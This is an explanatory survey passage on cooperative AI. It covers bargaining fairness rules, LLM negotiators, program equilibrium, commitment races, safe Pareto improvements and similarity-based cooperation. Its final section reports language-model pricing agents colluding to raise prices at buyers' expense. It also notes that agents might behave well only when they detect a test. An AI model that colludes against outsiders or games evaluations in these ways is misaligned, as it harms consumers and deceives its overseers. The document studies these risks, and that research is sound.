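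Nash showed that his rule is the only one that is efficient, impartial, unaffected by units and independent of irrelevant alternatives. The last condition means that adding options doesn't change the choice unless the rule selects one of the new options. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected this condition and proposed a different rule. If each firm had work for only 50 hours, both rules would split the hours 50–50. If the first firm's workload then doubled, Nash's rule would keep that split, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would change it to 67–33, because it gives each firm the same fraction of the most that firm could gain, in this case two thirds.

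Kalai and Smorodinsky replace Nash's condition with the requirement that an agent never lose because its own options improve. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose the feasible payoffs have corners at (0, 0), (0, 100), (75, 75) and (100, 0), so that the Nash rule gives each agent 75. A new technology replaces the corner (75, 75) with (100, 70). For any positive payoff to the first agent, the second can now get more than before, yet the Nash rule lowers the second agent's payoff from 75 to 70. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give both about 77. Under that rule, however, an agent can still lose when the other side's options improve. In the computing example, the second firm loses 17 hours only because the first has taken on more work.

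All these rules also depend on agents reporting honestly. If the second firm's agent falsely claims to have 100 hours of work, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives it 50 hours instead of 33. Rules that measure gains from the no-deal point also give agents a reason to improve their own fallback, or damage the other side's, before they bargain.

### Two fair demands that cannot both be met

Suppose the first firm's agent insists on the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and the second firm's agent insists on the Nash rule. They demand 67 and 50 hours, a total of 117 when only 100 are available, so they reach no deal and get nothing. Each asked only for what a recognised rule of fairness would give it. If each had applied the other's rule, they would have asked for 50 and 33 hours and left 17 unclaimed.

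Either agent would gain by lowering its demand, so this is not a conflict trap in the strict sense. But an agent may be unable to lower its demand if its owner has committed it to one rule.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied this problem among reinforcement learners in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). Researchers had typically tested cooperation in games with one obvious cooperative outcome, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Stastny and colleagues added a repeated game in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones.

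| | Other chooses Bach | Other chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Choose Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the higher total, while Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. A shared coin toss between the two concerts gives the players average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the Nash product. The rules conflict because the payoffs are asymmetric. If the payoffs were 3, 2 for Bach and 2, 3 for Stravinsky, a fair coin toss would satisfy every impartial rule.

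The researchers trained agents with LOLA and with a form of tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat agent learns the joint plan that maximises a chosen measure of welfare, follows its own part and punishes a partner that departs from the plan. The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs, as if two companies had built them. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, they typically cooperated. In the concert game and an unequal version of the Coin Game, they did somewhat worse when both favoured the same measure of welfare and much worse when they favoured different ones.

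In the unequal Coin Game, the players get the highest total by always collecting a shared coin together, but one benefits more than the other. A measure that penalises inequality, like the inequity-averse rewards described earlier, lets the other player sometimes take a coin for itself. When one tit-for-tat agent maximised the total and the other used the inequality measure, they scored 0.12 on a scale where 0 is failure and 1 is the best result by either measure. They scored 0.92 when they swapped measures. A likely reason is that each agent's measure favoured itself in one of these pairings and its partner in the other, as with the demands for 117 and 83 hours. The agents also punished some behaviour that followed a different idea of fairness, because they mistook it for defection.

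As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave agents a list of acceptable welfare measures. If an agent finds that its partner is using a different one, it picks again at random from its own list. It punishes only actual defection. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making one agent flexible in this way raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible.

But a flexible agent follows whatever rule a stubborn partner prefers. In the computing example, two stubborn agents get nothing. If only one is stubborn, it gets its preferred split. If both are flexible and each split is equally likely, they average 58 and 42 hours. The owners are therefore in a game of Chicken, where each wants a stubborn agent if the other's is flexible and a flexible one if the other's is stubborn.

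This remedy also assumes that the agents know each other's rewards, and it uses a list of measures and a switching procedure that the researchers wrote by hand. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AI developers may need to agree beforehand on the standards their agents will use. Agents can also disagree about facts, such as how credible a threat is, so it proposes that they first settle on a shared model of their situation. (The next section covers changes to bargaining that need no agreed standard.)

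### Language models that bargain for users

Tests with language models have focused more on bargaining skill than on competing ideas of fairness. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports that both agents requested the same amount of a shared resource in 12.5 percent of rounds. This habit looks like fairness, but nearly half of those rounds had suboptimal outcomes. Although dividing the resource equally saved the agents from having to find out what each needed, they had different projects, so an unequal split could have been better for both.

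Unequal skill can also decide who gains. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over real products such as cars and electronics. They compared weaker models with DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest, on 39 deals that all the pairings had completed. Against a DeepSeek-R1 buyer, weaker sellers received 9.5 percent less on average than a DeepSeek-R1 seller did. Against a DeepSeek-R1 seller, weaker buyers paid about 2 percent more than a DeepSeek-R1 buyer did. These are price differences, so the effect on profit can be much larger. A seller whose costs are 80 percent of the usual price would lose almost half its profit if the price fell by 9.5 percent.

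The weaker models in that comparison, including GPT-3.5, are now old, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar gap between newer ones. Claude models traded belongings for 69 employees without asking them to approve the deals. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and carried out the trades from one of them. In two versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent.

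For the same item, Opus sold for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 for fairness, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred what they got with Haiku. Asking users whether a deal was fair may therefore not reveal that a weaker agent is costing them money. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic's staff, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other markets.

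A more capable model does not always get the larger share. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between nine models, in which a buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment. Capability strongly affected the total gain and how well models avoided mistakes. The least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the most capable group never did.

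But the model's developer better predicted how the gain was split. When the same model played both sides, buyers averaged 40 percent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's flagship was the weakest seller against other developers' flagships, keeping 27 percent. A stronger model could still do better than a weaker one from the same developer. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 percent, while a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2 percent. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) likewise reports no consistent link between model size and performance, although larger Gemini models did better.

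Of the settings that Liang and Xu varied, the patience specified in the prompts explained 90 percent of the variation in how the models divided the gain. Bargaining theory predicts this kind of effect. If two sides take turns making offers, with discount factors per round of 0.95 for the first side and 0.90 for the second, the first can expect 69 percent of the gain when it makes the opening offer. An owner can freely set this number in a prompt, regardless of how much delay actually hurts them. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the seller's original asking price.

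### Averages that hide a loser

Experiments with larger groups need measures that summarise many payoffs. Efficiency is usually the group's total or average reward. Equality is often one minus the Gini coefficient:

Equality = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ| / (2*N* Σᵢ *r*ᵢ),

where *r*ᵢ is agent *i*'s payoff and each sum runs over all *N* agents. It equals 1 if all payoffs are the same and approaches 0 if one agent in a large group has everything. In games with a renewable resource, a common measure of sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps scores about 500, while a group that harvests steadily but strips the map by step 300 scores about 150.

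These measures can miss an agent that gets nothing, as the three groups of five agents in the table show. The last column is the fifth root of the product of the five payoffs, which is a version of the Nash product that assumes each agent gets 0 if there is no deal.

| Payoffs | Average | Equality | Lowest payoff | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 20 | 20 |
| 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 | 24 | 0.8 | 12 | 22.4 |
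| 30, 30, 30, 30, 0 | 24 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third groups have the same average payoff and equality score, but only the third has a member who gets nothing, a difference that shows up in the lowest payoff and in Nash welfare.

In Mohamed and colleagues' experiments, the most productive groups often had an agent that lost out. They also reported the lowest return of any agent and chose settings partly by Nash welfare. Fairness also depends on the period over which returns are measured. In Escape Room, if the same three agents pull the lever every time, they each lose a point in every episode, but if the role rotates evenly, each of the five agents averages 3.4 points per episode. Mohamed and colleagues gave agents a running record of everyone's estimated returns across episodes, which reduced the weight of further gains for an agent that had been ahead, and the agents then shared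 the costly role.

### Agents, users or people affected

The bargaining rules all take the list of parties as given, so none of them determines who should be on it. This is a practical problem for AI agents because an owner can copy an agent. Suppose two users each have enough work for all 100 hours of computing time, and one runs a single agent while the other runs four copies. An equal split among agents gives the users 20 and 80 hours, while an equal split among users gives them 50 each. Maximizing the Nash product also gives the second user 80 hours if each copy counts as a separate party. The total-welfare rule is unaffected by copying only if each hour counts once. If all four copies report their user's whole payoff as their own, the rule gives that user all 100 hours.

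Dividing the hours by how many agents each user has can even create a new Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each user starts with one agent and can add a copy at a cost worth 5 hours. If neither does, each gets 50 hours. If only one does, that user gets 67 hours, worth 62 after the cost, and the other gets 33. If both do, each still gets 50 hours, worth only 45 after the cost.

Allocating resources to users rather than to agents removes the incentive to copy agents. Tomašev and colleagues consider one such scheme, in which users get equal budgets. This approach requires a way to stop one person from registering as several users.

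A user can also represent many people. If one user is a housing cooperative with 30 members and the other is a single investor, an equal split between users gives the investor half, while an equal split among people gives the investor about 3 percent. Counting people seems more natural if the agents' payoffs matter only because they represent human interests. If AI agents had interests of their own, there would be reason to count them too, but whoever could copy them most easily could still claim a larger share. Counting everyone affected would also include people who have no agent in the negotiation, such as the customers of two firms whose agents agree on a price.

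## Commitment and mutual transparency

Two agents that insist on different ideas of a fair split can lose a deal because neither can back down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents have the opposite problem of being unable to commit. Each would bind itself to cooperate if this also bound its partner, but neither has a way to do so.

An agent makes a credible commitment when it binds its future conduct in a way that others can verify and rely on. An agent that commits to cooperate unconditionally gives its partner no reason to do the same, and one that commits unconditionally to a high demand may cause a conflict. Commitments are more useful when they depend on what the other agent has committed to. Software may be well suited to such conditional commitments because one program can read another before acting.

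### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) lets owners choose programs instead of actions. Each owner submits a program without seeing the other's. Each program then receives the text of both and decides whether to cooperate or defect. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, so no owner can gain by submitting a different program.

A program can compare its own text with the other program's, cooperating if they are identical and defecting otherwise. If both owners submit this program, each gets 2. If one owner switches to a different program, the other's program defects, so the owner who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, without payments or a mediator. This is possible because an owner's choice of program affects its partner's move, whereas an agent's choice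 in the ordinary game does not.

R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described this program in the 1980s. Tennenholtz also proved that a folk theorem like the one for repeated games holds for programs in a single round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that any outcome that gives each agent at least 1 on average can be an equilibrium. For example, two identical programs could have the row agent cooperate 60 percent of the time and the column agent cooperate every time. The row agent would average 2.4 and the column agent 1.2, and neither owner could gain by changing its program. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium too.

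Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are brittle. An extra space in one program makes both defect, even though they would otherwise behave identically. For their programs to cooperate, owners who have never met would have to choose the same text, character for character.

### Cooperating without identical code

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, solved this with programs that prove things about each other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a later version that works as follows:

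1. The program searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it.
2. If it finds one, it cooperates.
3. Otherwise, it defects.

An opponent can't exploit this program, because a sound proof system never proves that a defector will cooperate. But it is not obvious what two copies will do, since each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other does.

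Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves the circularity. It shows that if a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. If the statement "both copies cooperate" had a short enough proof, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so it can prove that both copies cooperate. The copies will find that proof if they search far enough.

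A program can also simulate its opponent, but two programs that simulate each other may never stop. In Oesterheld (2018), *Robust program equilibrium*, the program avoids this by cooperating without simulating with a small probability, such as 5 percent. The rest of the time, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the result. The chain of simulations then ends after 20 steps on average. Two such programs always cooperate with each other. Against a constant defector, the program cooperates 5 percent of the time, so the defector averages 1.1, less than the 2 it could have had by cooperating.

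Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the simulating program and the proof-based ones cooperate with each other. These methods would be of limited use if each worked only with programs of its own kind. However, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) prove in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that simulation can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

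Reading code has also proved difficult in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but analysing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models may make this easier. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found that models could write programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it.

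### Revealing information only to a partner that will not abuse it

Private information can also lead to a fight, even when the parties can prove their strength. Economists have shown that when disclosure has no downside, those who stay silent look weak, so nearly everyone discloses. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example where this argument fails, because a country that lets inspectors measure its army also shows them its weak point.

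Suppose A and B dispute $100 and a fight costs each of them $20. B wins 75 percent of the time if it is strong and 25 percent if it is weak, and A thinks there is a one-in-five chance that B is strong. A makes a single offer. An offer of $5 satisfies a weak B and gives A $77 on average. Satisfying a strong B takes $55, which would leave A with $45. A therefore offers $5, and B fights if it is strong.

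B's weak point is in one of two places. If A attacks the right one, it gains $5 and B loses $10. If A attacks the wrong one, A loses $10. A won't guess, but it will attack if inspectors find the weak point. The table shows what happens when B is strong.

| What B does | B gets | A gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hides its strength and fights | $55 | $5 |
| Admits inspectors, accepts $55 and suffers the attack | $45 | $50 |
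| Admits inspectors only after A has bound itself to a $60–40 split and no attack | $60 | $40 |

B prefers fighting to opening itself to inspectors unconditionally. Both sides prefer the last row to a fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's device makes this last arrangement possible. Each player submits a commitment that determines what it will do and whether it will disclose its information, depending on the others' commitments. If everyone submits the agreed commitment, they all disclose their information and carry out the plan. If one player submits a different commitment, the others share information only among themselves and punish that player. In the example, the plan could also give a weak B $10. A would then average $80, compared with $77 when it offered $5 and risked a fight.

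This device uses verified information, so the players cannot lie to it, and they can reach a wider range of agreements than they could through an arbiter who relies on their claims. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the players can reach any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each of them at least as much as it could get if the others punished it and hid their information.

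The theorem assumes that players can prove their private information, can't escape their commitments, agree on the initial probabilities and share a trustworthy random signal. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current systems lack such abilities and present the result as an upper bound on what very transparent agents could achieve. Their basic device also recognises only exact matches, as Tennenholtz's program does. They therefore extend Oesterheld's simulation method to private information, but the resulting equilibrium is only approximate, so a player might still gain a little by deviating.

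### Is this the code that runs?

All these results assume that an agent sees the program that will actually control its partner's behaviour. But an owner could show a cooperative program and run a different one. A digital signature can prove who published a file and that nobody has altered it, but not that the file controls the agent. A partner could offer a copy for testing, but the copy might behave well only because it detects the test, or the owner might use a different version elsewhere.

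Tennenholtz's model, in which a shared computer runs both programs, suggests one answer, which is that both owners could submit their code to a host they trust. This brings back the outside party that mutual transparency seemed to make unnecessary. The host would not need to judge the agents' conduct, but it would need to control the final action as well as run the programs. Tennenholtz points out that a computer can run the programs without having the authority to carry out their decisions, and an owner who can override a program is not committed to what it decides.

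Seeing the genuine program also isn't enough if it is too complicated to predict. This is a particular problem with language models, whose behaviour depends on their prompts and tools as well as on billions of numerical weights.

Verification can be imperfect, however. Suppose an owner in the Prisoner's Dilemma shows a cooperative program but runs one that defects. The owner gets 3 if the fake goes unnoticed and 1 if the partner detects it in time to defect. An honest owner gets 2, so honesty is the better choice if partners detect more than half of all fakes. A larger temptation payoff would require a higher detection rate.

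Duclaux and colleagues study partial transparency more generally. In their model, a program receives a set of probabilities for which program its opponent might be, instead of the opponent's code. For example, an agent may know only that its partner comes from a certain model family. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both how much cooperation agents could sustain in equilibrium and how much survived selection by replicator dynamics.

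### Two agents that both commit first

Better tools for commitment can also make conflict more likely. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni (2026) imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource. Because verifying what the other has done takes time, each may lock in the demand before learning that the other has done the same, and by then neither successor can give way.

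With Fearon's numbers, two sides split $100 equally if neither locks in a demand. If only one does, it gets $60 and the other accepts $40. If both do, they fight, which is worth $30 to each. A side does better by locking in if the other is less than 50 percent likely to do so. This is a game of Chicken, and in the equilibrium where both sides randomize, each locks in half the time. They then fight one time in four, and each averages $45 instead of the $50 it would get if neither locked in.

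A side that sees its rival has already committed will accept the $40, so each side has reason to commit first. This commitment race leaves the agents little time to consider whether their demands are wise or to consult their owners.

Conditional commitments may not end the race to commit first. An agent could demand 60 percent unless it discovers that its rival has locked in an incompatible demand. But a rival that knows this can lock in 60 percent for itself and expect the agent to back down. The agent may therefore decide that an unconditional demand is safer.

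### Keeping the demands but changing the fight

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. It addresses the damage from incompatible demands without trying to settle who should get what. Suppose two agents each demand either 40 or 60 of 100 hours of computing time. They get what they demand unless both demand 60, in which case the talks fail. They could agree in advance that each will instead get 10 hours if both demand 60.

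| Demands | Original result | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |
| 60 and 40 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| 60 and 60 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

As long as the demands stay the same, no agent can lose from this change. The agents also don't have to agree on a fair division, which is an advantage over the bargaining rules in the previous section.

One way to make such a change is a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017. Suppose an extortionist threatens to delete a firm's database unless the firm's agent pays. The agent refuses one threat in five, and losing the database costs the firm $50,000. The firm could make its agent care slightly more about a worthless file than about the database. The extortionist then does better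 by threatening the file, provided it is no harder to delete. The agent pays as often as before, but when it refuses, the firm loses only the file. This saves the firm an average of $10,000 per threat, and the extortionist is no worse off. It works only if the extortionist believes that the agent cares about the file.

Another way is a renegotiation program, which DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe. The program starts from whatever bargaining strategy its owner would have used anyway:

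1. It checks whether the other agent also uses a renegotiation program. If not, it follows the original strategy.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their original strategies.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that result, it plays its part in the improvement.
4. If their proposals differ, it follows the original strategy.

In an extreme example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence. The other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they would make the same demands, but if these clashed, each would try to seize control without using such a device. They could go further and honour the result of a simulated war. With Fearon's numbers, an even simulated war would be worth $50 to each side, instead of $30 for a real one, because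 neither would pay the $20 cost of fighting. DiGiovanni cites single combat between champions as a historical precedent, which could similarly spare two armies a battle.

### When agents would accept such a change

A change that would benefit every agent if demands stayed the same may also change the demands. In the example with 40 and 60 hours, an agent should demand 60 only if the chance of its rival doing the same is below one-third. If a clash gives each agent 10 hours instead of nothing, that threshold rises to 40 percent. In the equilibrium where both randomize, clashes rise from 11 to 16 percent of cases, and each agent still averages 40 hours because bolder demands cancel the entire benefit of the change.

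Agents therefore have reason to take part only if doing so won't make their rivals bargain harder. The agenda describes two versions of this condition. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand as it would if its rival had refused to take part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demand as it would if it had known beforehand that the rival would refuse. An agent that demands 60 percent whether or not its rival takes part meets the first condition. If it would have demanded only 50 percent had it known that the rival would refuse, it fails the second. Which condition rivals would insist on is an open question.

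Oesterheld and Conitzer gave the first formal account of safe Pareto improvements in 2022. In their model, owners send delegates to play a game without knowing how they will play. The owners can instead give the delegates a different game, chosen so that every owner does at least as well as in the original however the delegates play, as long as their play meets some mild assumptions. DiGiovanni notes that this leaves a gap in the justification, because an owner might prefer a third set of instructions to both games, even though the new game is better than the original.

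In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues tried to close this gap with improvements that work for any original programs, and gave conditions under which self-interested agents would choose to take part. Their method leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. In the computing example, an agent that concedes to a demand for 60 hours keeps 40, so two agents that both demand 60 would each get at least 40. The guarantee is weaker when agents make larger demands. If both demand 90 hours, each is guaranteed only 10.

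These results assume that agents commit at the same time, can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs, and don't expect rivals who opt out to bargain harder against those who take part. The agenda treats all three as open to question. It also says one of the 2024 algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

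Even willing agents may disagree about which improvement to adopt. One might propose that they get 10 hours each after a clash, while the other proposes 5 and 30. Unless their proposals match, they get nothing, so the original bargaining problem returns on a smaller scale. DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce this problem by letting each agent propose a set of acceptable improvements instead of a single one.

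Developers might also rule out these methods too early. For example, they might forbid an AI system to change its goals without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war left nobody able to approve, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests a narrow exception for such a case. A surrogate goal may also work only if the agent adopts it before making other commitments, because an owner that chooses its demands after learning that threats will fall on a worthless file has little to lose by resisting those threats.

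The agenda includes testing whether language models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and finding out which research on the subject the models can do reliably. DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use such improvements by default, so the main argument for this work is how much damage the exceptions could do.

### Cooperation between similar agents

Some agents might cooperate without any binding commitment, because they think alike. If an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma knows that its partner will make the same choice, it can expect a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Two copies of one language model with the same instructions may come close to this situation.

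The argument fails under causal decision theory, which has an agent consider only what its choice will cause. Its cooperation doesn't cause a separate partner to cooperate, and defecting gains it 1 whatever the partner does. Under evidential decision theory, an agent instead treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that philosophers in the 1970s connected this dispute with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a large sum in a box only if it expected the player to leave a second, smaller prize behind.

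The dispute doesn't affect program equilibrium, where submitting a different program changes the partner's move. The same is true if agents submit policies that respond to a measurement of how different the policies are. Such a policy can cooperate when the measured difference is small, so an owner who submits a defecting policy increases the difference and loses the partner's cooperation. Even a causal reasoner would therefore have reason to submit the cooperative policy.

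*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models do when they are simply told a similarity score. Nine models played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma at scores from 0 to 100 percent, with ten samples for each decision. Six models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, switching fully to cooperation between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent similarity, in 70 percent of its decisions, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every score.

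Whether an agent should cooperate at a given similarity score depends on what its partner does when it doesn't make the same choice. Cooperating is better above 50 percent similarity if the partner defects in those cases, and above 75 percent if it does the opposite of what the agent does. The models usually assumed the partner would defect. Kundu and colleagues' theory also puts the threshold at 50 percent, but it assumes that a partner copies an agent's change of strategy with a probability equal to the similarity score and otherwise keeps its original strategy.

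A score should matter only if it helps predict how the partner will play. To test this, models were told that the score came from one of ten sources, including moral dilemmas, a personality test and sequences of random die rolls or coin tosses. The source made little difference, even when the scores were random. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised the random scores as noise, and even they cooperated in about 25 and 67 percent of cases, respectively, when such a score was 100 percent. Three models also cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable.

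Tewolde calls such cooperation poorly grounded. It is also easy to exploit, since anyone who can present a false score can persuade many models to cooperate and then defect against them. Even an accurate score can mislead, because a model that shares its partner's views on moral questions may still defect every time, as GPT-5.4 mini did.

The researchers then had five of the models play each other with similarity scores based on their actual answers. When the score measured agreement on moral questions, the models gained about 73 percent of what full cooperation would have added. When it measured agreement on very hard exam questions, they gained under 2 percent because their answers differed so much. When the models judged for themselves how similar they were, they gave high scores even on the exam, especially when they saw each other's explanations. With those scores, they gained between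 40 and 80 percent.

More capable models may be more open to this kind of cooperation. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. Better models might also examine the source of a score more critically.

### Learning the action that everyone should take

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) builds the argument from similarity into a learning rule. It uses the economist John Roemer's idea of a Kantian equilibrium, in which each agent takes the action it would want all agents to take. A Kantian equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, it is mutual cooperation, even though either agent would gain by defecting while the other cooperates.

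A Kant-Q agent estimates the value of each action only for the case in which everyone takes it:

1. All agents act and receive their own rewards.
2. Each learns whether all of them took the same action, but not what the others did if they differed.
3. If the actions matched, each agent updates its estimate for that action. Otherwise, it changes nothing.
4. After training, it takes the action with the highest estimate.

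An independent learner's estimates go out of date when its partners change their behavior, but here the partners affect only how often it updates them. The researchers could therefore prove that all the agents' estimates converge to the same correct values if each action is matched often enough in every situation.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Kant-Q agents learned always to cooperate, while independent Q-learners learned always to defect. A second test used a simplified version of GovSim's fishery with eight possible catches. Five agents choosing at random would all pick the same catch only once in 4,096 attempts, so Kant-Q agents that explored separately learned very little, and their lake lasted 5.4 months on average. When the agents used a common random seed to explore together, groups of five and of 200 both kept the lake going for all 12 months, and every agent caught 120 tons.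 The best of the five-agent groups trained on their average reward also lasted 12 months, but its members caught 113 tons on average and divided the catch less equally.

Kant-Q suits a group of copies with the same role. It doesn't apply when agents have different actions or values, because "everyone does the same" then has no clear meaning. It also doesn't protect against an outsider. If one agent always defects, the others never see a round in which everyone cooperates, so they can't update their estimate for that outcome and don't learn to punish the defector. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest testing whether the other agents reason in the same way and switching to the best selfish reply if they don't. Such a test would need better evidence than the similarity scores that most language models accepted.

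## Cooperation that harms outsiders

A single defector could ruin a group of Kant-Q agents, but a group that cooperates successfully can also harm outsiders. This is collusion, which differs from conflict and miscoordination because the agents do manage to cooperate. They can behave the same way toward each other whether or not their cooperation is harmful, so an observer has to look at its effect on people outside the group.

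### Two sellers and their buyers

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs $1 to make, and each charges either $2 or $3. Forty buyers each want one unit. Thirty would pay up to $3 and ten up to $2. Buyers choose the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices match. A buyer's gain is the most they would pay minus the price.

| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
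|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 and $2 | $20 | $20 | $30 | $70 |
| $2 and $3 | $40 | $0 | $30 | $70 |
| $3 and $3 | $30 | $30 | $0 | $60 |

For the sellers, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging $3 is cooperation, so the remedies for a conflict trap work here too. If the sellers meet repeatedly and use Grim Trigger, they can keep the price at $3 when the chance of another round is at least one half, as in the standard game. A contract that makes an undercutter pay the other seller $25 would keep the price at $3 even in a single round.

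Raising the price from $2 to $3 is a Pareto improvement if we count only the sellers, who together gain $20. The buyers lose $30, which is $10 more than the sellers gain, because ten buyers go without a product they value at $1 more than it costs to make.

### Learning algorithms that raise prices

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learners set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. They typically settled on prices well above the competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of a single round) and somewhat below the monopoly price (what a single owner of both firms would charge). If one firm cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Collusion weakened with three or four firms but remained substantial.

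The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so it was unclear whether it would happen among real firms. However, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites some evidence from research on German petrol stations. Profit margins in local two-firm markets rose after both firms adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need long training in each market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested them in a market like Calvano's for 300 rounds. Each model saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales, and could leave itself notes. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

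GPT-4 sellers whose instructions simply repeated the profit goal charged more than the competitive price, and sometimes more than the monopoly price. Those whose instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales charged 1.69 on average. In a February 2026 repeat of the experiment, GPT-5.2 sellers with the first set of instructions charged 1.79 on average, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Their profits rose only about 43 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

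To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the GPT-4 simulations and replaced a seller's plan. A warning about price wars raised the seller's next price by about 0.04 on average, and plans to undercut the rival lowered it by about the same amount. An agent's owner might not suspect any of this, since ChatGPT answered no when the researchers asked whether it would lead a merchant to collude. Competition law mostly targets agreements between people, so it may not cover high prices that emerge without one.

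Collusion can also hurt sellers. In auctions where two language models bid for an item, each bidder kept an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value, at the auctioneer's expense, when prompts emphasised the benefits of low bids. When prompts emphasised winning, the average was 0.6 percent.

Communication makes collusion easier. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 sellers drifted above the competitive price without talking and came close to the cartel price once they could talk. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* reports a simulation in which three sellers who could message each other fell into a pattern where one tried a higher price and the others followed. In a second simulation, the sellers agreed at the outset to fix prices.

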